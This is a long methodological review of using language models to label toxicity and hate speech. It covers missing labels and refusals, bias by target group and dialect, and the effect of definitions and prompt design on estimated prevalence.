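The simplest option is to drop the unlabelled comments, as Sun and colleagues did when scoring the models. This leaves the prevalence estimate unchanged only if the model would have flagged the same share of the missing comments as of the rest. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) removed every text that a model had refused to edit, to avoid biasing its results. In a prevalence study, this can introduce bias, because the refused texts are often the hateful ones.

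Other researchers count a missing label as non-toxic, sometimes without intending to. A script that looks for the word "toxic" and treats everything else as harmless will count every refusal and error message as non-toxic. Yue used the same rule when testing cut-offs for the ratings from 0 to 100, so a comment without a rating never counted as flagged. The rule assumes that none of the unlabelled comments are toxic, which is unlikely if a filter blocked them for offensive language.

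Selvanayagam and Kurti made the opposite assumption and counted all 144 refusals as "hateful". They reasoned that content that breaks the model's hate speech policy triggers its safety filters. But their own examples contradict this. GPT-4o mini refused a meme with the text "indians evolution after 15august1947", which the dataset labels non-hateful, and a neutral photograph of a Pride parade.

Their table of results is captioned as excluding refusals, but its counts add up to 487, the number of memes with refusals included. If the refusals are in the table, the 217 memes counted as hateful consist of 144 refusals and 73 memes that the model flagged. By the reference labels, 104 of the 217 were not hateful. The model flagged only 73, so counting refusals as hateful would have mislabelled at least 31 of them.

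On that reading, the estimated share of hateful memes depends heavily on how the refusals are counted:

| Treatment of the 144 refusals | Estimated share of hateful memes |
|---|---|
| Count them as non-hateful | 15.0% |
| Drop them | 21.3% |
| Count them as hateful | 44.6% |
| Reference labels, for comparison | 25.7% |

None of the three rules gives the right answer. Dropping the refusals comes closest here, but the model's other errors also affect these figures, so this result doesn't justify dropping them in general.

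Researchers can also fill the gaps with labels from another source. Becker and colleagues labelled the malformed cases by hand, and Pipal and colleagues tried a conventional classifier wherever Haiku returned no answer. Haiku had left older Black voters unlabelled disproportionately often, which distorted its estimate of the age gap between White and Black voters. The conventional classifier removed the error caused by missing labels but not the error caused by wrong ones.

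### Setting bounds on the result

A researcher who doesn't know what the missing comments contain can still work out how much they could matter. Suppose a model receives 10,000 comments, returns no usable label for 300 and flags 970 of the remaining 9,700. The lowest possible flag rate assumes that all 300 are benign, and the highest assumes that they are all toxic:

lowest = 970 ÷ 10,000 = 9.7%

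highest = (970 + 300) ÷ 10,000 = 12.7%

Dropping the 300 unlabelled comments gives 970 ÷ 9,700, or 10.0%. This is equivalent to assuming that only 30 of them are toxic, so the result is close to the lower bound. The bounds always differ by the share of comments without a label, here 3 percentage points. As *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes, such bounds are valid but can be wide when much of the data is missing. For the memes, they are almost 30 points apart.

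A small loss can matter more when a study compares groups. Suppose half of the 10,000 comments open a thread, the other half are replies, and all 300 missing labels belong to replies:

| | Opening comments | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| No usable label | 0 | 300 |
| Flagged | 500 | 470 |
| Flag rate, missing comments dropped | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Flag rate, missing comments counted as benign | 10.0% | 9.4% |
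| Flag rate, missing comments counted as toxic | 10.0% | 15.4% |

If the researcher drops the missing comments, replies look exactly as toxic as opening comments. Under the other two rules, replies look either slightly less toxic or 50% more toxic, so the researcher can't tell which group is more toxic without knowing more about the 300 missing comments.

Labelling some of the missing comments by hand narrows the range considerably. If people label a random 100 of the 300 and find 56 toxic, the same share as among Becker and colleagues' malformed cases, then about 168 of the 300 are toxic. The overall estimate becomes (970 + 168) ÷ 10,000, or 11.4%, plus or minus about a quarter of a percentage point because only 100 were labelled. This corrects only for the missing labels, so if the model over-flagged many of the other 9,700 comments, the true prevalence could still be below the lower bound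 of 9.7%.

### What a study should report

A study should report how many comments it lost to each cause, separately for each model and for each group it compares. *EnigmaForge* includes a table of this kind that separates blocked requests, transmission failures and invalid answers. GPT-6 Astra lost 50 of its 600 attempts to transmission failures and none to filters, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 155 to filters. These causes need different remedies. Resending a request can fix a dropped connection or a badly formatted answer, and Sun and colleagues reran such cases before counting refusals. Resending is less likely to help if a filter blocked the text.

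The study should also hand-label a sample of the missing comments, using the same question and the same number of raters as for the reference labels, and report what share is toxic. It should give its main results twice, first counting every missing comment as benign and then counting every one as toxic. If the finding holds both times, the missing labels can't have produced it. If it doesn't, the hand-labelled sample shows which assumption is closer to the truth.

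## Do the gaps differ by type of abuse and by group?

An overall error rate for toxic speech averages over very different comments, such as an insult to another reader, a swear word aimed at nobody and a call for violence against a religious group. A model can match the human labels closely overall and still estimate poorly how common threats are, or how much abuse one group receives.

### Agreement on "toxic" can hide disagreement on the type

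Suppose people and a model each sort 200 comments into insults, profanity, threats and non-toxic comments. A confusion table counts every pairing of labels, with people's labels in the rows and the model's in the columns. These counts are invented:

| | Model: insult | Model: profanity | Model: threat | Model: non-toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People: insult** | 40 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 50 |
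| **People: profanity** | 22 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| **People: threat** | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| **People: non-toxic** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| **Total** | 69 | 17 | 14 | 100 | 200 |

The model and the human annotators agree on 190 of the 200 comments if all three types of abuse count as toxic, and kappa is 0.90. But of the 95 comments that both call toxic, they assign only 61 to the same type, and kappa for the type is 0.38. The model labels 22 of the annotators' 40 profane comments as insults, so it reports 69 insults where the annotators report 50, and 17 cases of profanity where they report 40.

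Something similar happened in a study of Twitch, where people stream video games live while viewers chat. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) used Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to label about 20 million chat messages. The model first classified each message as toxic or not, given the preceding ten seconds of chat as context. It then assigned each toxic message to one of eight subclasses from Twitch's moderation rules: aggression, bullying, four kinds of discrimination, sexual terms and swearing.

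Three games researchers independently labelled 100 of the messages, half of them toxic, without seeing the model's answers. These are the average kappas, with the individual values in brackets:

| | Toxic or not | Eight subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Model against each person | 0.53 (0.44, 0.46, 0.70) | 0.42 (0.24, 0.33, 0.70) |
| People against one another | 0.55 (0.48, 0.51, 0.66) | 0.32 (0.18, 0.26, 0.52) |

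Agreement between the model and the human raters fell when they had to name the subclass, and agreement among the raters fell further. The model agreed with two of the three raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Its average agreement with people was higher because of the third rater, whose kappa with the model was 0.70.

In the most common mismatch, which made up 30.6% of all disagreements, the model's label was bullying and the human label was profanity. In another 16.1%, the model's label was aggression and the human label was bullying. Both percentages would be consistent with a total of 62 disagreements, with 19 of the first kind and 10 of the second.

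The sample contained only 50 toxic messages, too few to show much about the rarer subclasses. If they had the same mix as the whole corpus by the model's labels, about 30 were bullying, seven were aggression and five were swearing, leaving about seven across the other five subclasses. The kappa of 0.42 is therefore not evidence that the model recognises misogyny or racism.

### When two labels are both right

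The most common mismatch on Twitch, between bullying and profanity, may not be a mistake by the model or the annotators, because an insult that contains a swear word is both. The model could give each message a second label, and it combined bullying with profanity in 43% of the toxic messages. Fuchs and colleagues do not say whether a matching second label counted as agreement in their test. They suspect that some of the disagreement comes from Twitch's categories rather than from the model.

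Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, measured how many labels a text needs. Ten people read each of 15,063 texts and chose every category that applied from a list of 15. After a majority vote, the texts had 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 each. If a dataset keeps only one label per text, a model that picks another valid label is marked wrong. Many of these texts are requests to chatbots or chatbots' replies, so the average may be different for online comments.

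An apparent difference between communities can also arise because two categories are hard to tell apart. On Twitch, the model labelled 34% of the toxic messages in single-player shooter streams as aggression, compared with 12% to 18% in the other three genres. It labelled 40% as bullying, compared with 59% to 64% in the other genres. Aggression and bullying were the pair that the model and people confused second most often, and their combined share was similar in all four genres, at 74% to 78%. Viewers of shooter games may make more threats, or the model may mistake talk about violence in the game for aggression. The 100-message check can't show which explanation is correct.

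### Separate yes-or-no questions

Researchers can avoid forced choices by asking about each category separately. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) did this with posts on X about the 2024 US election. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, labelled each post for conspiracy claims, hate speech, speculation, sensationalism and satire, and a post could receive several labels or none. Three crowd workers labelled each of 1,000 randomly chosen posts in the same way.

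| Category | Kappa, pairs of people | Kappa, pairs of models | Kappa, models' majority and people's majority | Posts caught by models' majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Sensationalism | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 62% |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 85% |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 49% |

The last two columns give results for the pooled votes of three models, averaged over different trios. For sensationalism, the table gives the range of kappas instead of the published average, 0.31, which lies outside that range and so must be a mistake.

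Agreement still varied widely between categories, so forced choices aren't the only cause. Conspiracy had the highest kappa in every column and satire the lowest, which suggests that some categories are harder for both people and models. Pairs of models and pairs of people both gave the same answer on satire for more than 90% of posts, mainly because the label is rare. After correction for chance, however, the models agreed with one another much better than people did. The models' pooled answers still matched people's poorly, so models can evidently apply a category in a similar way to one another but differently from people.

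The 85% for speculation overstates how well the models agree with people. Depending on the model, they applied this label to between 33% and 59% of posts, and a labeller that uses a label this often will catch most of the posts that people chose. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31.

Hate speech is the only one of the five categories that is clearly a type of abuse, and the models' majority label missed 36% of the posts that people called hateful. Individual models also differed most on this label, with kappas from 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.46 for GPT-4o. The definition of hate speech was unusually broad because it included false statements that damage a person's reputation. The models labelled only 4% to 9% of posts as hate speech, so these figures probably rest on a few dozen hateful posts.

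For hate speech, the kappa of 0.43 measures agreement between two majority votes, while the human kappa of 0.32 measures agreement between individuals, so the higher figure doesn't mean that models label hate speech better than people.

### Fewer labels, better agreement

Hasan and colleagues, whose models often confused the six labels for Bengali comments, also tested what happens when there are fewer labels to confuse. The full set was sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda and not hateful. The researchers removed labels step by step for the smallest model in each of six families. These are the kappas with the human label when the prompt told the model to act as an annotator who was a politician:

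| Model | Six labels | Five | Four | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

With two labels, every model agreed closely with people, including three that had hardly agreed with them when there were six. Hasan and colleagues found that removing the label "offensive" improved agreement most. This is probably because a threat or a sexual insult is also offensive, so the label overlaps with several others.

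The improvement may come partly from easier comments. Hasan and colleagues do not explain what they did with comments whose label they had removed. If they dropped them, they removed the comments that were hardest to classify. The six-label figures come from a separate run, so the improvement from six labels to five could have other causes too. All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may confuse fewer labels.

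The Bengali study also includes scores for identities such as Muslim, Hindu, female and journalist. These mostly show how a model's answers change with the role it plays, because the researchers kept the comment the same and changed only the identity they assigned to the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers differed by 31% depending on whether it played a journalist or someone who wasn't one. Testing for differences between targeted groups would require changing whom the comment is about.

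### The group a comment is about

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built such a test from a template. Each hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and continued with one of about 55 hateful phrases. Most also included a call to exclude or harm the group. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences, so only the name differed. Positive and neutral sentences brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

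Seven systems scored the sentences for hate on a scale from 0 to 1. Four were models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The other three were classifiers: Perspective and the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, which is large on a scale of this length. These are the highest and lowest averages for four of the targets:

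| Target | Highest average | Lowest average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Christians | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Asian people | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Black people, named by the most severe slur | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The systems differed most over groups defined by education, special interests or class, and least over those defined by sexual orientation, gender or race. They also gave lower scores to hostility towards the first set of groups. Sentences about interest groups, such as animal rights activists, averaged 0.50, while the same sentences about groups defined by sexual orientation averaged 0.82.

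Much of the gap between systems is unrelated to the target, however. Mistral's moderation service gives almost everything a high score. It averaged 0.94 over all the hostile sentences, while Perspective averaged 0.51, a gap of 0.43. The gaps for Christians and Asian people are slightly smaller, and the gap for "woke people" is only about 0.1 larger. The scores from OpenAI's moderation service vary more between groups, averaging 0.81 for sentences about Christians and 0.42 for the same sentences about "woke people".

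The four models also differed less from one another than they appear to in the table. For "woke people", they ranged from 0.46 for GPT-4o to 0.74 for Mistral Large, about half the range across all seven systems.

Fasching and Lelkes asked the models for a yes-or-no label as well as a score, and worked out the score at which each model switched from no to yes. Mistral Large switched at about 0.4 for sentences about Christians, about 0.5 for those about Asian people and above 0.6 for those with anti-Black slurs. Turning its scores into labels with a single cut-off would therefore give different results for these groups than asking for the labels directly. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its figures for those are less certain.

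Fasching and Lelkes compared the systems with one another and not with raters, so their results don't show how far any system is from people. If two systems give the same sentence very different scores, they can't both match the human view, but the comparison doesn't show which one is closer. People might want some of the differences between groups. Many definitions of hate speech cover religion and race but not political views or hobbies, and the researchers deliberately gave the models no definition. Perspective scores toxicity rather than hate speech, so its lower scores are hard to compare with the rest.

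### Target groups and human labels

Becker and colleagues did compare a model with people group by group. Besides labelling their own collection, they had GPT-5-mini relabel an older one, HateBenchSet, which contains about 7,800 machine-written texts about 34 groups, each with a human label. The model's F1 for hate was 0.865 overall, but it varied with the target:

| Target group | F1 for hate |
|---|---|
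| Christian | 0.959 |
| Mormon | 0.955 |
| Men | 0.915 |
| Non-binary people | 0.771 |
| Black | 0.761 |
| Asian | 0.754 |

Differences in the share of hateful texts could explain only part of this spread. F1 rises with that share even if a model's error rates stay the same. In Becker and colleagues' newer collection, the share ranged from about 38% to 53% between groups, which would move F1 only from about 0.83 to 0.88 at the model's overall error rates. Chance is also unlikely to explain the extremes, because each group has about 230 texts, enough to keep random variation in F1 to about 0.02 in most cases.

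The group scores don't show whether GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged harmless texts or missed hateful ones. Over the whole collection, it labelled 748 non-hateful texts as hate and 270 hateful texts as non-hate, so over-flagging is the likelier reason for the low scores. The model may have flagged harmless statements about Asian, Black and non-binary people, but confirming this would require the false-positive and false-negative rates for each group. The texts are also unlike real comments because language models wrote them, and some of the smaller models occasionally produced nonsense.

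*Lost in Moderation* (2025) shows in more detail how a group's name can cause over-flagging. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services: Perspective and those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They replaced neutral terms for marginalised groups with their dominant counterparts, such as a term for a Latino identity with "White", and kept the rest of the sentence the same. This isolates the effect of the term, much as Yue's edits isolated the effect of "you".

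Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the hate score in every service and every set of sentences. The effect depended on the word, with "gay" adding 0.24 on average and the broader label "LGBTQ+" only 0.05. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "White". Training data may be the reason. In HateXplain, one of the hate-speech datasets, 85% of posts containing the test's neutral terms were labelled hateful by humans. A classifier trained on similar data could learn to treat the term itself as a sign of hate.

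The most extreme result came from Google's service on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements about minorities. The service flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements.

The group a service handles worst can change with the dataset. The audit measured how well each service separated hateful from harmless comments, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On Civil Comments, OpenAI's service did worst on comments about LGBTQ+ people, at 72%, and best on those about Latino people, at 87%. On HateXplain, it did best on posts about LGBTQ+ people, at 95%. A gap between two groups on one site is weak evidence that the same gap exists on another. These services are classifiers, so general models may not make the same errors, but researchers can run the same swap on any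 model.

### The dialect a comment is written in

A labeller may also treat people differently based on how they write. African American English has its own consistent grammar, and a labeller who mistakes its features for rudeness will over-flag the people who use it.

Human labels already have this problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or if its author identified as African American. Human raters became significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect.

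Replacing people's labels with a model's does not remove the bias against African American English. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate-speech datasets. They trained classifiers on the model labels for each dataset and ran them on tweets in African American English and in standard American English. The classifiers assigned the African American English tweets to categories such as hate, abuse and racism more often, and had a higher false-positive rate on those tweets.

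Okpala and Cheng also named the dialect in the model's prompt. This increased the rate at which the model put tweets in African American English into the negative categories, whereas telling human raters the dialect had reduced it. The experiment does not show why they reacted differently. Raters who are told the dialect may recognise that a word is ordinary in it, while a model may connect the dialect's name with hostile text. Researchers can't assume that an instruction that makes people fairer will do the same for a model.

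This design tests the models only indirectly, because the classifiers could have strengthened or weakened any bias in the models' labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) examined the ratings themselves.

Of the 19 models in that 2026 study, 18 rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard American English. The average gap was 0.091, much smaller than the 0.774 gap in how professional the texts sounded. All 19 models also rated the writers of the African American English texts as less educated. A small gap in toxicity ratings would change more yes-or-no labels if many comments were close to the cut-off.

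Biased reference labels make this kind of over-flagging hard to measure. If raters wrongly labelled some harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, a model's flags on those tweets would be counted as correct. The measured false-positive rate would then understate how often the model wrongly flags tweets in the dialect.

### Reclaimed terms and counter-speech

Some comments use the words of hate speech without hateful intent. Members of a group may reclaim a slur and use it among themselves, and people who answer hate speech often quote it. A labeller who sees only a single comment's text usually can't tell who wrote it or what it was replying to.

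Hartmann and colleagues looked for such cases among the mistakes of the five moderation services. Two of the researchers read 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged and recorded the apparent reason for each error. These are four of the reasons, as shares of each service's false positives:

| Reason | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
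| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed term | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |

The 10% for OpenAI is the share of errors in the sample that involved a reclaimed term, not the share of reclaimed terms that its service flags. If reclaimed terms were rare in the datasets, the service could have flagged every one of them and still produced this figure. Measuring the flag rate would require collecting reclaimed uses and counting how many each service flags. The two researchers also judged between 2% and 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful, so the reference labels were not always right.

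The positive sentences that Fasching and Lelkes constructed give some idea of how models handle slurs used without hostile intent, though sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" aren't natural examples of reclaimed language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the sentences with anti-Black slurs as hateful despite the praise, with average hate scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them scores between 0.02 and 0.14. A researcher studying a community that often uses a reclaimed slur could therefore find a great deal of hate speech or almost none, depending on which of the two they used.

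## How much of the gap comes from the wording of the question?

Models and people can disagree without either being wrong if they use different definitions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of an insult to another player in an online game, which may count as toxic but not as hate speech.

The gap can also come from the form of the question, such as whether a prompt contains one comment or six, or from an idea of toxicity that the model learned in training and may apply however the prompt defines toxicity or arranges the question. Models and people can disagree even when the wording is the same. In Yue's study, Haiku answered the same question as the raters and still flagged three times as many news comments as they did.

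### Broad and narrow definitions

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), a Caltech study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how nine models respond to different definitions of a label. Each model labelled 1,000 posts from each of five main datasets: two collections of tweets, chat from online games, comments on Fox News articles and a Jigsaw collection of forum comments. The simplest prompt gave only the label's name, such as "toxic" or "hateful". Other prompts added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples or both, and some used definitions from other datasets. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, came out between 2023 and early 2025, so newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

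The borrowed definitions differ in breadth. The narrow ones require an attack on someone's identity, such as race or religion, while the broad ones cover almost anything rude or discouraging. The table compares the models' flag rates with the share of toxic posts in the reference labels, in percentage points:

| Borrowed definition | Breadth | Flag rate minus reference share | Average stated confidence |
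|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Twitter | narrow | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, Fox News | narrow | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Toxicity, GameTox | medium | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| Offensive language, OLID | medium | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| General toxicity, Perspective | broad | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity, CONDA | broad | +13.1 | 88.5% |

Switching from the definition with the narrowest effect to the one with the broadest changed the models' flag rate by about 25 percentage points, but their stated confidence hardly moved. It averaged 87.0% with no definition and was highest with one of the narrow definitions. A researcher who pasted the wrong definition into a prompt therefore could not tell from the confidence scores. Casanova and colleagues point out that a model's confidence describes how sure it is under the instructions it has, not whether those instructions suit the study.

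They also conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with the gaming definition to 78.4% with the Twitter one, a spread of 17 points, against about 5 between models. But the 17-point spread comes from the dataset where definitions mattered most, while the 5-point spread is an average over datasets. With both averaged, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 82.6% between borrowed definitions and from 76.8% to 82.3% between models, so the two choices mattered about equally.

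When the models applied the Fox News definition to other datasets, their accuracy averaged 82.6%, slightly above the 82.0% they averaged with each dataset's own definition. But only the second average includes the Fox News comments, on which the models did worse than on most of the other datasets.

Adding detail to a definition doesn't reliably help. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the characteristics under attack, the possible consequences and a statement that hate can be implicit. They built new definitions from these elements, keeping the wording of each element fixed so that only the content varied, and tested them on three small, older models and three hate-speech datasets. More detailed definitions reduced misses in some cases and false alarms in others, with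 no consistent effect across models. The extra detail helped most where a post required a fine distinction, as with implicit hate.

### The definition a model already has

Casanova and colleagues also measured how closely a model's own idea of toxicity matched each dataset's definition. They did this in three steps:

1. They asked the model to describe, in its own words, what content qualifies as the concept in question.
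2. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, on both the model's description and the dataset's definition.
3. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher the closer the texts are in meaning, and averaged it over six encoders.

The researchers call the result definition-specific familiarity. They compared it with accuracy on the prompts without a definition, using all 54 pairings of the nine models with six datasets (the five main ones and a sixth added as a check).

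Models labelled more accurately when their descriptions were closer to the dataset's definition (correlation 0.74), but much of that correlation reflects differences between datasets. The descriptions were close to the definition for the Twitter hate-speech dataset, where accuracy was about 90%, and much further from the one for the Jigsaw comments, where it was about 71%, but the Jigsaw comments could also be harder to label. After the researchers removed the average differences between datasets, the partial correlation was 0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62), so models whose descriptions were closer to the definition still tended to label the same dataset more accurately. The match accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy.

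A model might also do well because it had seen the posts in training. To test this, the researchers gave models the first 40% of a post and measured how closely the models reproduced the rest. Three versions of this measure had partial correlations with accuracy between −0.15 and −0.19, so memorising the posts doesn't seem to explain the models' accuracy.

The 0.41 is weaker evidence that a model's own definition causes its errors. The calculation adjusts for the dataset but not for the model, and a more capable model might both write a better description and label more accurately. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. The measure is still easy to use for comparing candidate models, since it requires no labelled posts.

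### Errors that better prompts don't correct

If a model's first answer comes from a fixed concept of toxicity, a better prompt should often fail to change it. Casanova and colleagues found that a later prompt corrected 34.8% of the errors that models made when given only the name of the label.

That figure mixes good prompts with bad ones, because it also includes the borrowed definitions. The effect of the right definition alone follows roughly from other results. It raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0% and changed 11.3% of the labels. With a yes-or-no label, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so:

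errors corrected + errors created = 11.3 per 100 posts

errors corrected − errors created = 82.0 − 80.3 = 1.7 per 100 posts

The right definition corrected about 6.5 of the original 19.7 errors per hundred posts, or about a third, but about 4.8 new errors cancelled most of the benefit.

How often a new prompt corrected the model's errors depended on how confident the model had been. It corrected 51.8% of errors where the model had stated a confidence between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% where the stated confidence was above 90%. The rate also fell at the lowest confidence levels, because many of those posts were single words from game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", and no definition can supply the missing context.

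Repeated correction didn't work well either. For six of the models, the researchers took up to 100 errors per dataset and tried three prompts in a row, first adding examples, then the right definition, and finally a request to reconsider. By the end, the models had corrected 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of the errors they had made with confidence above 90%. Each new prompt included the model's earlier answers, which may have made the models more likely to repeat them.

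A model that resists correction may have a fixed idea of toxicity, but it may instead be unable to apply the definition, or safety training may restrict its answers. Casanova and colleagues say their study can't separate these causes. Some reference labels may also be wrong, in which case a model should keep its answer.

### One question or two

Hakimi and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the form of the task, using a two-step question to label German TikTok comments. They collected 467,660 comments on videos from six German political parties, posted between January 2024 and September 2025. After cleaning, 277,902 remained, and they used Llama 3.3 to pick out the 25,974 that discussed immigration. As a check, they had GPT-5.2 read 500 of the comments Llama had excluded, and it found no reference to immigration in any of them.

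GPT-5.2 labelled the 25,974 comments twice. It called 30.2% of them anti-immigrant when asked a single question, and 21.8% when asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it was hostile. The share was 21.7% among the 1,200 comments that several raters had labelled, so splitting the question appears to remove the gap.

The match is partly a coincidence, because the percentages describe different comments. The researchers had drawn the raters' comments from a sample of 5,000 in which 40% had been flagged under the single question, compared with 30.2% of the whole pool. On those 5,000 comments, the raters flagged 22.8% and GPT-5.2 flagged 28.1% with two questions. The raters' votes can be weighted to allow for this. They agreed with about 48.5% of the flags from the single question and flagged about 5.7% of the remaining comments, which gives:

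raters' flag rate in the whole pool ≈ 0.302 × 0.485 + 0.698 × 0.057 ≈ 18.6%

GPT-5.2 therefore flagged about 3 points too many comments with two questions and about 12 too many with one. The flag rates and the agreement with raters also show what happened to the individual labels in the sample of 5,000:

| | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged by GPT-5.2 | 2,000 | 1,405 |
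| Over-flagged, approximately | 1,030 | 570 |
| Missed, approximately | 170 | 300 |
| Cohen's kappa with raters | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The two-step question cut the number of over-flagged comments by almost half and improved overall agreement, but it also increased the number of missed comments.

Hakimi and colleagues attribute the improvement to splitting the question. They say a single question lets a model flag any comment that combines words about immigration with a negative tone, while separate questions make it consider who the negativity is aimed at. The results by topic fit this explanation. On welfare and economic competition, the share of comments that GPT-5.2 flagged fell from 62% to 34%, which is almost exactly the raters' share. On personal hostility towards other people, it fell from 35% to 16%.

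But the definition changed along with the number of steps. The single-question prompt counted "opposition towards immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, or immigration policies" as anti-immigrant, so a model that followed it would flag criticism of policy. The two-step prompt asked whether the people themselves were disparaged, although it still listed calls for stricter borders as a sign of this. It also asked for a one-sentence reason for each answer. The researchers didn't test these changes separately, so any of them could have lowered the flag rate.

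With the same two questions, Qwen3.5 flagged 30.6% of the pool, about the same share as GPT-5.2 did with the single question. Turning off Qwen3.5's reasoning raised this only to 32.0%. Switching models therefore made about as much difference here as rewriting the question.

The effect of splitting the question is easier to isolate for raters, because the written guidelines stayed the same. Ten people answered the single question in a pilot, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.175. A new group answered the two questions, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.49 on the first 200 comments and 0.43 on the next 950 that several people labelled.

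Part of this improvement may come from the choice of raters. The researchers recruited eight people for the new group and dropped two after a qualification test, one for failing attention checks and the other for agreeing poorly with everyone else about hostility. Removing a rater who disagrees automatically raises agreement, but the effect here is probably modest. The rater dropped for poor agreement had an average kappa of 0.13 with the others, and including a similar rater would have lowered the group's average from 0.49 to about 0.39, still more than twice the pilot's figure.

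### Batches, order and requests for confidence

To test form alone, a researcher has to keep the definition the same and change only how the question is put. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, did this with 3,000 tweets and seven models, including GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4. The models labelled each tweet for offensive language and for hate speech. The researchers varied three things:

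- whether the model gave the two labels in separate prompts, together with offensive language first, or together with hate speech first
- whether a prompt contained one tweet or six
- whether the model also had to state its confidence.

Combining these options gives twelve designs, any of which a researcher might reasonably choose. Each model labelled all the tweets three times under every design, for about 756,000 labels per category. These are the average changes in the share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful, in percentage points:

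| Change in design | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Six tweets per prompt instead of one | −5.9 | +1.8 |
| Both labels together, offensive first, instead of separately | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| Both labels together, hateful first, instead of separately | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| Asking for confidence | +2.3 | −1.0 |

The choice of model affected the share of tweets labelled hateful more than any of these did. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets hateful on average, compared with 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini. For offensive language, the models' averages were only about nine percentage points apart.

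The effects differ widely between models. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered the offensive share by 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 0.1 points for GPT-5.4. The same change raised the hateful share for three models and lowered it for the other four. A researcher therefore can't use the average effect from this study to correct another model's labels.

Reiter and colleagues allowed for these differences when they compared the overall effects of design and model. Design mattered more for offensive language, where the estimated prevalence had a standard deviation of 5.6 points between designs and 3.3 between models. The choice of model mattered more for hate speech, where the figures were 5.7 and 6.9. Much of the variation between designs for offensive language probably comes from Llama 3.1 8B, because batching changed no other model's share by more than 6 points. GPT-5.4 was the steadiest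 overall, and no design change moved either of its shares by more than 3.6 points.

The estimated share of hateful tweets ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all the combinations of model and design, but the standard deviation between runs of the same combination was about 0.4 points. A researcher who ran one design three times with the same model would get nearly identical results, and so wouldn't see how much the estimate depends on the choice of model and design.
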